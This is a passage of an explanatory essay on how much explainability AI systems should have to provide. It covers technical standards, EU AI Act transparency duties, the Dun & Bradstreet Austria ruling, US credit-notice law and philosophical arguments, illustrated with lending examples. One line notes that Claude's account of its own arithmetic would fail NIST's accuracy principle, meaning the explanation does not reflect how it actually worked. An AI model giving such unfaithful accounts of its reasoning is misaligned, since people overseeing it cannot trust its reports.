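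Winikoff and colleagues' alternative scoresheet has one entry for whether the reliability of a system's explanations is "low" or "high", and another for what the developers did to ensure that reliability. When they filled it in for ChatGPT as a travel adviser, ChatGPT did well on the range of questions it could answer, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. They also suggest looking for two cases that share every fact mentioned in the system's explanation but that the system treats differently. If our lender refused someone "because of high debt" and accepted someone else with equally high debt, the explanation would have left something out. So far only its creators have used the scoresheet, and "high" has no numerical definition.

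### NIST and ISO/IEC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021, which separate the questions that IEEE's levels combine. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The intended audience should be able to understand this explanation. The explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is sufficient. Claude's account of carrying the one, from the first section, would satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. But NIST doesn't set a figure for how many people must understand an explanation, how accurate it must be or how much confidence is sufficient.

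The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Unlike IEEE, ISO and IEC treat transparency as separate from explainability.

The specification defines a reason broadly. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the decision. A *justification* is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. An explanation may express either one, and an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A lender could therefore give an applicant a good reason for refusing her a loan that played no part in the decision, and it would still count as an explanation, although NIST's accuracy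 principle would rule it out.

A companion standard on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), classifies the information that organisations might disclose about an AI system and relates it to what different people need.

| Document | Numerical or pass-fail threshold | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Pass-fail for each level; no numbers for understanding or accuracy | Which level each group needs |
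| NIST's four principles | None | How well a system must meet each principle |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | None; it gives guidance on methods | The method, the measure and the pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | None; it is a classification | What to disclose, and how much |

### The European standards

Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 12792 unchanged, as EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025, but this doesn't settle what the EU AI Act requires. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) found no tangible threshold for transparency in the Act, which leaves the technical details to later work.

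A different standard, prEN 18229-1, is planned for this purpose and covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European Commission wanted the standards that support the Act by April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. Once a standard is finished, the Commission must still list it in the EU's Official Journal before a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In the meantime, a lender using EN ISO/IEC 12792 has an agreed vocabulary for what it discloses, but has to decide for itself how much disclosure is enough.

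## How precise are the legal duties to explain?

Most laws that require explanations use words such as "meaningful", "sufficiently" and "main" without defining them. Lawyers distinguish *rules*, whose content the legislator fixes in advance, from *standards*, whose content a regulator or judge works out case by case. (A standard in this sense is not a technical document like IEEE 7001.) A program could apply the rule "Tell the loan applicant which four facts lowered her score the most", but somebody has to judge whether a lender's letter meets the standard "Give her meaningful information".

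### Why a legislator may want a vague word

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the choice between rules and standards in 1992 largely in terms of cost. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the legislator has to think through the cases beforehand, but it is easier to apply. Under a standard, people pay for legal advice before they act and for a judgment if they end up in court. Rules are therefore worth the effort when similar cases come up very often, as loan refusals do. A law that covers exam marking, recruitment and border control as well as loans has no typical case to write a rule for.

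A standard can also cover systems that nobody foresaw, and it is harder to evade than a precise rule. Suppose a rule requires a lender to name the four features that lowered an applicant's score the most. The lender could split "missed payments" into ten features, one for each kind of bill, so that none of them makes the list. A judge deciding whether the explanation was meaningful can take this trick into account. Legislators can also often agree to require a "meaningful" explanation when they could not agree on a number.

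The EU's AI Act had required organisations to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In July 2026, EU lawmakers removed that threshold because they concluded that a strict duty would not suit every organisation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires only measures that support the development of AI literacy. No organisation has to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual, according to a new sentence quoted in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

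The disadvantage of a standard is that an engineer has to build the system before anyone has said what the standard requires. Finding out can take years, as it did in a dispute over a phone contract in Vienna.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the EU Court of Justice, a mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

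Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In one case, CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

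The agency had told CK her score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". CK could learn almost nothing from this phrase. Suppose a score depends equally on a person's age, sex and address. Unless that person knows how many points her address earns, she can't work out whether her score should be high or low. The score the agency sent CK also indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

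In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna administrative court, which then had to decide exactly what the agency must do, because an order to provide "meaningful information" couldn't be enforced without specifying what that information was.

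The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed four things that CK should receive. For the borrower with 16 points on the five-line credit card, they would be these:

| What the expert wanted disclosed | On the credit card |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | Aged 40, 60% of credit limit in use, nine credit lines, no real-estate loan, one late payment |
| The mathematical formula | Add up the points for the five facts |
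| The value given to each of her facts | 0, 6, 1, 0 and 9 points |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | For example, any age under 52 gets 0 points and any age from 52 gets −2 |

With this information, the borrower could recalculate her score. But a dishonest lender could invent a formula that produces one person's score, so the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. An invented formula would have to fit all of them. However, such a list may contain other people's personal data.

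### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires. The Court began by comparing the GDPR's official translations. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean roughly "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, which made the standard more demanding without making it more precise.

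The judges learned more from the purpose of the right. A person subject to a fully automated decision may express her point of view and contest the decision, which she can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court of Justice therefore concluded that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give the explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company cannot refuse to explain the system because it is complex.

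Sending CK a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. A printout of weights would therefore not satisfy the GDPR, although it would make any neural network "explainable" in Erasmus and colleagues' sense. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, the Vienna court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

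The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference and how it had actually arrived at the result that led to the refusal.

The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. She may therefore have to rely on somebody else to check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to check it herself, and the ruling does not clearly give her that right.

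The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). So the ruling, which came 64 months after the 2019 decision, didn't settle whether CK should get everything on the expert's list.

### How much of the ruling a program could check

A lender can turn much of the judgment into tests if it keeps a record of each decision and the version of the model that made it.

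| What the Court asked for | What a program could check | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the company used | Whether the list in the letter matches the inputs in the log | Whether to list inputs that made no difference |
| The procedure "actually applied" | Whether the calculation described gives the recorded results for this applicant and others | How closely a simplified description must match |
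| How different data would have changed the result (a suggestion) | Whether the model gives the stated result for the altered data | Which alterations to report |
| A concise and intelligible form | The number of words and the reading level | What the limits are, and whether applicants understand |
| Enough to contest the decision | Very little | Whether she could find grounds for a challenge |

The second test would have exposed the problem in Vienna, because a program could easily have detected the mismatch between a very good score and a refusal for poor credit.

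The third test is exact, but a useless letter can pass it. The lender that refuses people for a default, or for high debt combined with low income, could truthfully tell an applicant with all three problems that changing any one of them alone would have made no difference. A program would confirm this, but she would learn nothing about how to get a loan. Whether the letter satisfies the Court's suggestion depends on what she needs it for, and the program has no information about that.

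The expert's list would let CK check the calculation, whereas the Court wanted her to understand it. With a five-line card, the same half page would let her do both. With a neural network, the full formula would be useless to an ordinary applicant, and she could not check a short counterfactual against the model. The ruling does not require lenders to use interpretable models, but using them makes it much easier to comply.

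### "Sufficiently transparent" in the AI Act

The GDPR right belongs to the person affected, while Article 13 of the AI Act protects the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*). This gives a purpose by which to judge whether a system is transparent enough, but it doesn't specify how to measure transparency or set a minimum level.

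An inspector can check whether the supplier's instructions include most of what the article requires, such as the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, the known risks, the measures for human oversight and the computing resources it needs. The item closest to explainability is weaker because the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A supplier whose system has no such ability could argue that the item doesn't apply, although the general duty to be sufficiently transparent would remain.

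How much that general duty requires depends on what the deployer does with the output. A bank can interpret "26.8%" once it knows that this is a borrower's chance of falling at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. It doesn't need to know how the model works, so a well-documented neural network might pass. But if a hospital knew only the accuracy of the pneumonia model described earlier, it could misuse the model to decide whom to treat first. To use it appropriately, the hospital would have to know that the model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and probably why.

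The law firm Paul Weiss lists credit scoring and recruitment among the uses that the Act's Annex III counts as high-risk. For these stand-alone systems, the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. If the transparency standard is still unfinished in December 2027, suppliers will have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently" means, though the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 13, which may help.

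### "The main elements of the decision"

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" to the person affected. This covers cases that the GDPR right can miss, because the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. If the card flags a borrower and a loan officer properly reviews her file before refusing her, the decision may fall outside those provisions. Article 86 could still apply, because the decision would rest on the card's output. But the Act gives this right only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so a fully automated refusal like CK's is mainly a matter for the GDPR.

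"Main" is as hard to program as "meaningful". Suppose the officer refuses the borrower simply because she has at least 10 points. Here are three reasonable tests of which elements are main:

| Test | Late payment (9 points) | Balance (6) | Credit lines (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without it, she would have had fewer than 10 points | Yes | No | No |
| It contributed at least 20% of her points | Yes | Yes | No |
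| It added points | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can apply any of these, but Article 86 doesn't specify which one. The "decision taken" is the officer's decision, not just the model's output. If she had refused because of something the borrower told her in an interview, even a complete explanation of the card would leave out the main element of her decision.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should guide the reading of Article 86. The judgment and the article both concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful", and the Court derived the content of the right from its purpose. The argument is persuasive but limited. Under this reading, for example, a bank couldn't meet its duty by sending an algorithm.

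BEUC goes further and wants the explanation to let people recognise breaches of the Act itself, such as biased training data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. That would make the right more useful, but it reads a lot into the words "main elements of the decision". A bank can fully explain why it refused someone without describing how the supplier validated the model. BEUC has asked for official guidelines under which deployers would also explain decisions without waiting for a request and give reasons whenever they refuse to explain. The Commission must write guidelines on Article 13 but has no such duty for Article 86. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on Article 86 alone, is 60 pages long.

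### Whether Article 86 was postponed too

Article 86 of the EU AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of suppliers and deployers, but it did not move Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the page on Article 13 gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and the page on Article 86 gives 2 August 2026.

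Even so, it is doubtful whether a refused borrower can use the right yet. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the provision that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), has been postponed. One could reply that Annex III itself already identifies the systems.

A second obstacle seems more serious. The European Union also rewrote Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply. The Act binds the operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Any scoring system that a bank uses today predates the December 2027 start date, so the provision, read literally, frees the bank from Article 86 until someone significantly changes the system's design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

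A court might read the exemption more narrowly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, it is meant to let suppliers keep selling an unchanged product without further requirements or certification, and a duty to explain a decision to an applicant is not a product requirement. But the text of Article 111(2) refers to the whole Act. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it may therefore have very little practical effect before the end of 2027.

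Enforcement is also incomplete. When FPF updated its timeline after the Omnibus, it named only eight countries that had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, and three of those designations were provisional. Regulators and courts decide what a standard requires in practice, so in many countries the regulator that should help do this was not fully in place.

### Laws that ask for the key factors

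American credit law is older and much more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. Saying that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough.

The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but its official commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more precise. It defines the "key factors" in a credit score as the elements that adversely affected it, in order of their effect, and limits the list to four. The number of recent credit enquiries can be added as a fifth.

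The commentary even describes two ways to select the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she did worst by comparison. Suppose an American lender used the five-line card and refused anyone with 10 points or more. With these invented averages, the two methods disagree about the borrower with 16 points:

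| | Her points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Balance | 6 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Her main problem is her balance when she is compared with people who just passed, but her late payment when she is compared with everyone. Shapley values depend on a baseline in the same way. The commentary accepts both baselines, as well as any other method with substantially similar results. The applicant gets the same information either way if the lender lists both reasons, but if it lists only one, the reason she hears depends on the method.

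The American duty is precise about the form of the lender's answer but fairly flexible about its content. It also requires less than the Court of Justice does. According to the commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Even if that is the right factor, the applicant may not learn from it whether she had lived at her address for too short a time.

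However, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for the rule, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the closest reason on a sample form. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

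California's privacy regulator took an approach closer to the European one in rules given final approval in September 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, for example about jobs or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If a consumer asks, the business must tell her enough about the technology's logic for her to understand how it processed her data to produce its output about her, and must explain how it used that output. The answer may include the parameters behind the output, but the rules don't say how many, or how to rank them. Unlike European law, the rules let businesses withhold trade secrets without a procedure for a regulator or court to examine them first. The rules will also do little for many people refused loans, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law.

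South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for screening loans. As enacted, it requires operators to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. An inspector can easily check that a plan exists, but "main criteria" is as open as "main elements", and the operator has to explain them only as far as technically feasible. A lender with a five-line card could therefore have to give applicants a complete explanation, while one with a neural network could argue that it has to give them much less. In its 2022 circular, the American regulator took the opposite view, that a lender unable to give accurate reasons should not use the model.

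## How high should the threshold be?

Whether a lender should give up an accurate model it can't explain depends on why people should get explanations, and different reasons lead to different thresholds.

### Weighing benefits against costs

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing the level of explanation separately for each use of a system, in three steps. The first is to examine the context: who will receive the explanation, how people will use the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. The second is to find out which explanations engineers can produce, for example by altering the inputs and watching the output. The third is to decide what to explain about the whole model and about single decisions, taking into account costs such as creating and storing a log of every decision.

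One system may need several levels of explanation. If a semi-autonomous car fails to slow down for a cyclist, investigators need a detailed record of how it made its decisions. The driver only needs to know, in time to brake, that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist.

Beaudouin and colleagues emphasise that explanations are socially useful only if their total benefits exceed their costs. This rule excludes some explanations but doesn't choose among the rest. Suppose a lender has three options, with these invented figures for each refused applicant:

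| What the lender provides | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main reasons | £6 | £1 | £5 |
| The reasons, and the changes that would reverse the refusal | £12 | £3 | £9 |
| All of that, and a meeting with a loan officer | £20 | £15 | £5 |

All three are worth more than they cost, but the lender should stop at the second, because the meeting costs another £12 and adds only £8 of benefit. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (FCA, 2019), written by staff of two British regulators, recommends a similar balance. It calls this "sufficient interpretability", the point at which the demand for explanations meets the supply.

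Higher stakes don't always raise this threshold. They make it more valuable to catch errors, but also more valuable to avoid them. The FCA article suggests that a critically ill patient might be unwise to give up even a little diagnostic accuracy for an explanation.

The method is hard to apply because nobody knows how much discovering a wrongful refusal is worth. It also adds up gains and losses across people. If explanations cost 10,000 customers £2 each and save one applicant from a wrongful loss of £15,000, the total cost of £20,000 exceeds the benefit, so the method favours not explaining. The applicant may reasonably object.

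### Reliability in place of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that good evidence that a medical model works can make an explanation unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London wants medical AI to meet the same standard as drugs, preferably in randomised trials. Patients bear the risk when a hospital chooses a less accurate model. He concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without assurance of some offsetting benefit (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, 2023).

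Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed four grounds for trusting a model that nobody can follow. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists them as validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. He finds them promising but too vague to use as a standard. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition of reliability requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model could qualify by being slightly better than a bad predecessor.

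Grote also thinks the comparison with drugs fails. People often assume that a drug that works in a trial will work for similar patients elsewhere, but a model may fail in another hospital in the same city if that hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. During development, one model detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Several models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A trial in the hospital that supplied the X-rays might not have revealed this.

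Hospitals could respond by testing a model at every site and after every change of equipment. This keeps London's principle but makes it more expensive to follow, and some understanding of the model would help testers decide what to check. Reliability is a good substitute for understanding when errors show up quickly and the test conditions match those of use, but in lending, errors often take a long time to show up.

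### When a less accurate model does more good

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly. Doctors may reject advice from a system that has performed well, especially if it seems opaque. In one study, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine, and said it didn't have to be very accurate. Knowing why the system picked a region may be more useful for this purpose than greater accuracy. Even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is unreasonable, designers may have to respect it, because a system can't help patients if doctors ignore it. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

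They claim only that a less accurate system can do more good in some cases, and they don't cite a trial in which it did. An illustration with invented figures shows what such a trial would have to find. In 10,000 decisions, an opaque model makes 400 errors and a simpler one makes 500. Reviewers can't tell when the opaque model is wrong, so all 400 of its errors remain. They can follow the simpler model, and they correct a share r of its errors. The simpler model does better if

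500(1 − r) < 400, which means r > 20%

But reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn a share w of the simpler model's 9,500 correct decisions, the condition becomes

500(1 − r) + 9,500w < 400, which means r > 20% + 19w

| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors this adds | Share of the model's errors that reviewers must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | More than 20% |
| 1% | 95 | More than 39% |
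| 2% | 190 | More than 58% |
| 3% | 285 | More than 77% |
| 4% | 380 | More than 96% |
| 5% | 475 | Impossible |

The threshold rises steeply because the simpler model makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. Reviewers must correct over 100 more wrong decisions than they introduce.

In practice, reviewers would also change some of the opaque model's decisions. If they corrected 10% of its errors, r would have to be above 28% for the simpler model to end up with fewer errors, even with no correct decisions overturned. But if they distrusted the opaque model so much that they also overturned 1% of its 9,600 correct decisions, it would end up with 360 + 96 = 456 errors, and r would only have to be above about 9%. The distrust that Hatherley and colleagues describe could therefore make the less accurate model the better choice.

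The hospital would have to test whether real reviewers do well enough, because in the experiments described earlier, people who could see a model's formula sometimes corrected its mistakes less than people who couldn't. It would also have to weigh the errors by severity, since missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

### Explanation as a right

Someone whom a system treats badly may have a complaint even if the system makes very few errors. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a scoring model to identify poor teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that people in their position have a moral right to an explanation because they need one for *informed self-advocacy*, her term for being able to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and contest mistakes. This ability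 matters most when people can't avoid an institution that has power over them.

On her account, a protection is a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. So the lender has to be able to justify its practice to each applicant, and showing that explanations cost more than they save in total isn't enough.

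The right takes accuracy and cost into account. A lender may use a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that roughly describe how it works, as long as people can get free expert help. But Vredenburgh also wants people to be told why the rules are appropriate, which a counterfactual explanation leaves out. Her example is Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known they had grounds for one.

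When a model is so complex that any simple rules would be inaccurate, Vredenburgh sets the threshold by what is at stake. If the stakes are low, people have no right to an explanation. If the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, it may not use a procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. She counts criminal punishment as a harm and credit as an entitlement. If the institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, the explanation can be more abstract. The threshold also depends on the society, because a mistaken loan refusal does more damage where people need credit to get an education.

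Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. Krishnan's advice to pursue goals directly is relevant here, because an audit of hiring rates for people with and without a psychiatric diagnosis might have revealed discrimination without explaining anything to Behm. But such an audit would not help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's late payment, because she needs to know that the late payment counted against her.

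### Enough to contest or act

A narrower principle requires only what a person needs to challenge the decision or get a better one next time. It fits the Court of Justice's suggestion that a credit agency could state how different data would have changed the result. A contribution to Verfassungsblog similarly recommends keeping the standard that already applies to human officials, so that public agencies remain responsible for their decisions and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

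An advantage of this principle is that the task determines the threshold, and the explanation can be very short. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that sent people mistaken demands to repay welfare benefits because it treated their earnings as the same every fortnight. Once campaigners publicised this one fact, people with seasonal work could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

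However, people can contest only what they recognise as wrong. When Behm was told "You scored red", he had something to complain about only because his father was a lawyer. An explanation may also be enough for each applicant without revealing a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases. The principle is therefore a sensible minimum for what a lender tells an applicant, but it doesn't settle what an auditor should get.

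### Should machines have to be clearer than people?

Human officials often can't explain their decisions well either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) support a right to explanation but think many proposals demand more of machines than anyone demands of people. People give reasons for a decision without revealing the mental processes behind it, and they are often wrong about their own motives. The paper quotes a researcher who says human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant.

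We accept such reasons anyway, because they are the right kind for practical purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations based on physics, on a thing's design, and on beliefs and desires, and called the last kind the *intentional stance*. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we don't usually need a description of her neurons to understand why. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should be explained in a similar way, and that details of their inner workings are usually too long and technical to help.

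In 2018, a House of Lords committee reporting on AI opposed using any system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and finance, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this would keep the best tools out of the fields that could benefit most, and leave the decisions to people, who don't meet the standard either.

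The double standard seems to be common. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. But even if people have a bad reason for the double standard, there could be a good one.

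Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks that argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful, because it might be reasonable to ask for more transparency from machines, or from people as well.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for machines. They discuss the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is fair, but it leaves out the design's heavy reliance on one sensor, which is what engineers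 most needed to know.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people's behaviour sometimes needs an explanation of this kind, as when a neurological disorder makes a patient swear. But engineers can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design, and nobody can do that with a brain. We are also more responsible for things we design than for what other people decide. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is valuable, so if more of it is feasible without giving up too much else, there is a reason to demand it. Günther and Kasirzadeh call this demand a default that other considerations can override, such as the loss of a powerful model.

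Suppose a lender's officers decide half of its applications and a neural network decides the other half. Two refused applicants, one from each half, get the same letter, which says their debts are too high for their income. Both letters give a false reason. An officer refused the first applicant because he disliked the applicant's appearance. The network penalises everybody who applies through the second applicant's branch, because that branch once recorded incomes wrongly.

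The lender can rerun the network with lower debts, see that the refusal stands, and change other inputs until it finds the fault. It can't test the officer's decision this way, for example by changing the applicant's suit. Rerunning the network takes little effort and could help every customer of that branch, so Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that the lender should have to do it. Zerilli and colleagues are right that the letter should give the applicant the true reason in plain words, since a description of the network's layers would not help her.

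The two positions conflict more seriously if the lender can't find out why the network refuses people and its only alternative is the officers. If the officers would get 800 of 10,000 decisions wrong and the network only 400, banning the network would add 400 wrong decisions, and the officers' explanations may be untrue. Zerilli and colleagues' argument is strong in this case, but it is much weaker if the lender could use a scorecard instead, because the comparison with human deciders then no longer matters.

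### What regulators ask for

Financial regulators mostly set the threshold according to risk. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to conclude "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is acceptable depends on the context and on who is asking. They suggest demanding more explanation where errors could have serious consequences or where a bank must justify its decisions to outsiders. They note the irony that existing guidance often treats complexity as a risk and so demands the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

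Their boldest suggestion is a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would also need safeguards such as frequent testing, human oversight and a circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions.

They don't put a number on "significantly". The opaque model in the illustration makes 20% fewer errors than the simpler one. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 10,000 cases, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 1,000 cases each, the difference would be 40 errors against 50, which could easily be luck. Even if the gap is real, a regulator has to decide whether it is large enough.

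Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of risk, or limiting how far such models can reduce the requirement. The international Basel III rules already set a floor. A bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, on which the requirement is based, below 72.5% of the figure that the standard method gives. A stricter floor for complex models would limit the damage they could do even if they remained poorly understood.

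Regulators differ most over models that banks buy from other companies. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says such a model is not fit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate the model with the best information available. In a 2024 British survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. If strictly enforced, the Emirati rule would exclude a lot of the AI that banks already use.

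Insurance supervisors leave more room for choice. In a 2025 paper, their international association advises insurers to consider simpler models when the risks are high or the explanation tools are limited. It also advises them to consider other protections, such as human oversight, when they can't explain a very complex system as well as they would like.

Medical regulation in the United States is closer to London's principle. Grote reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates medical models the same way as other medical devices, such as ultrasound machines. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI recommends telling users how a device works and how well it performs, but sets no minimum for explainability.

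American law uses explanation to help decide whether software that advises doctors counts as a medical device. Since 2016, some of this software has been exempt. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 but still gives no figure for how much a doctor must understand. Explanation can partly replace evidence under this system, because software that a doctor can check may avoid the regulatory review that other software has to pass.

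### When an arbitrary cut-off matters

Nobody can show that a test should require 90% of loan officers to understand a model rather than 89%, but often this doesn't matter. In the illustration, the simpler model ends up with fewer errors than the other model once reviewers correct more than 20% of its errors. It has 405 errors left if they correct 19% and 395 if they correct 21%, so a regulator who sets the threshold slightly too high or too low does little harm.

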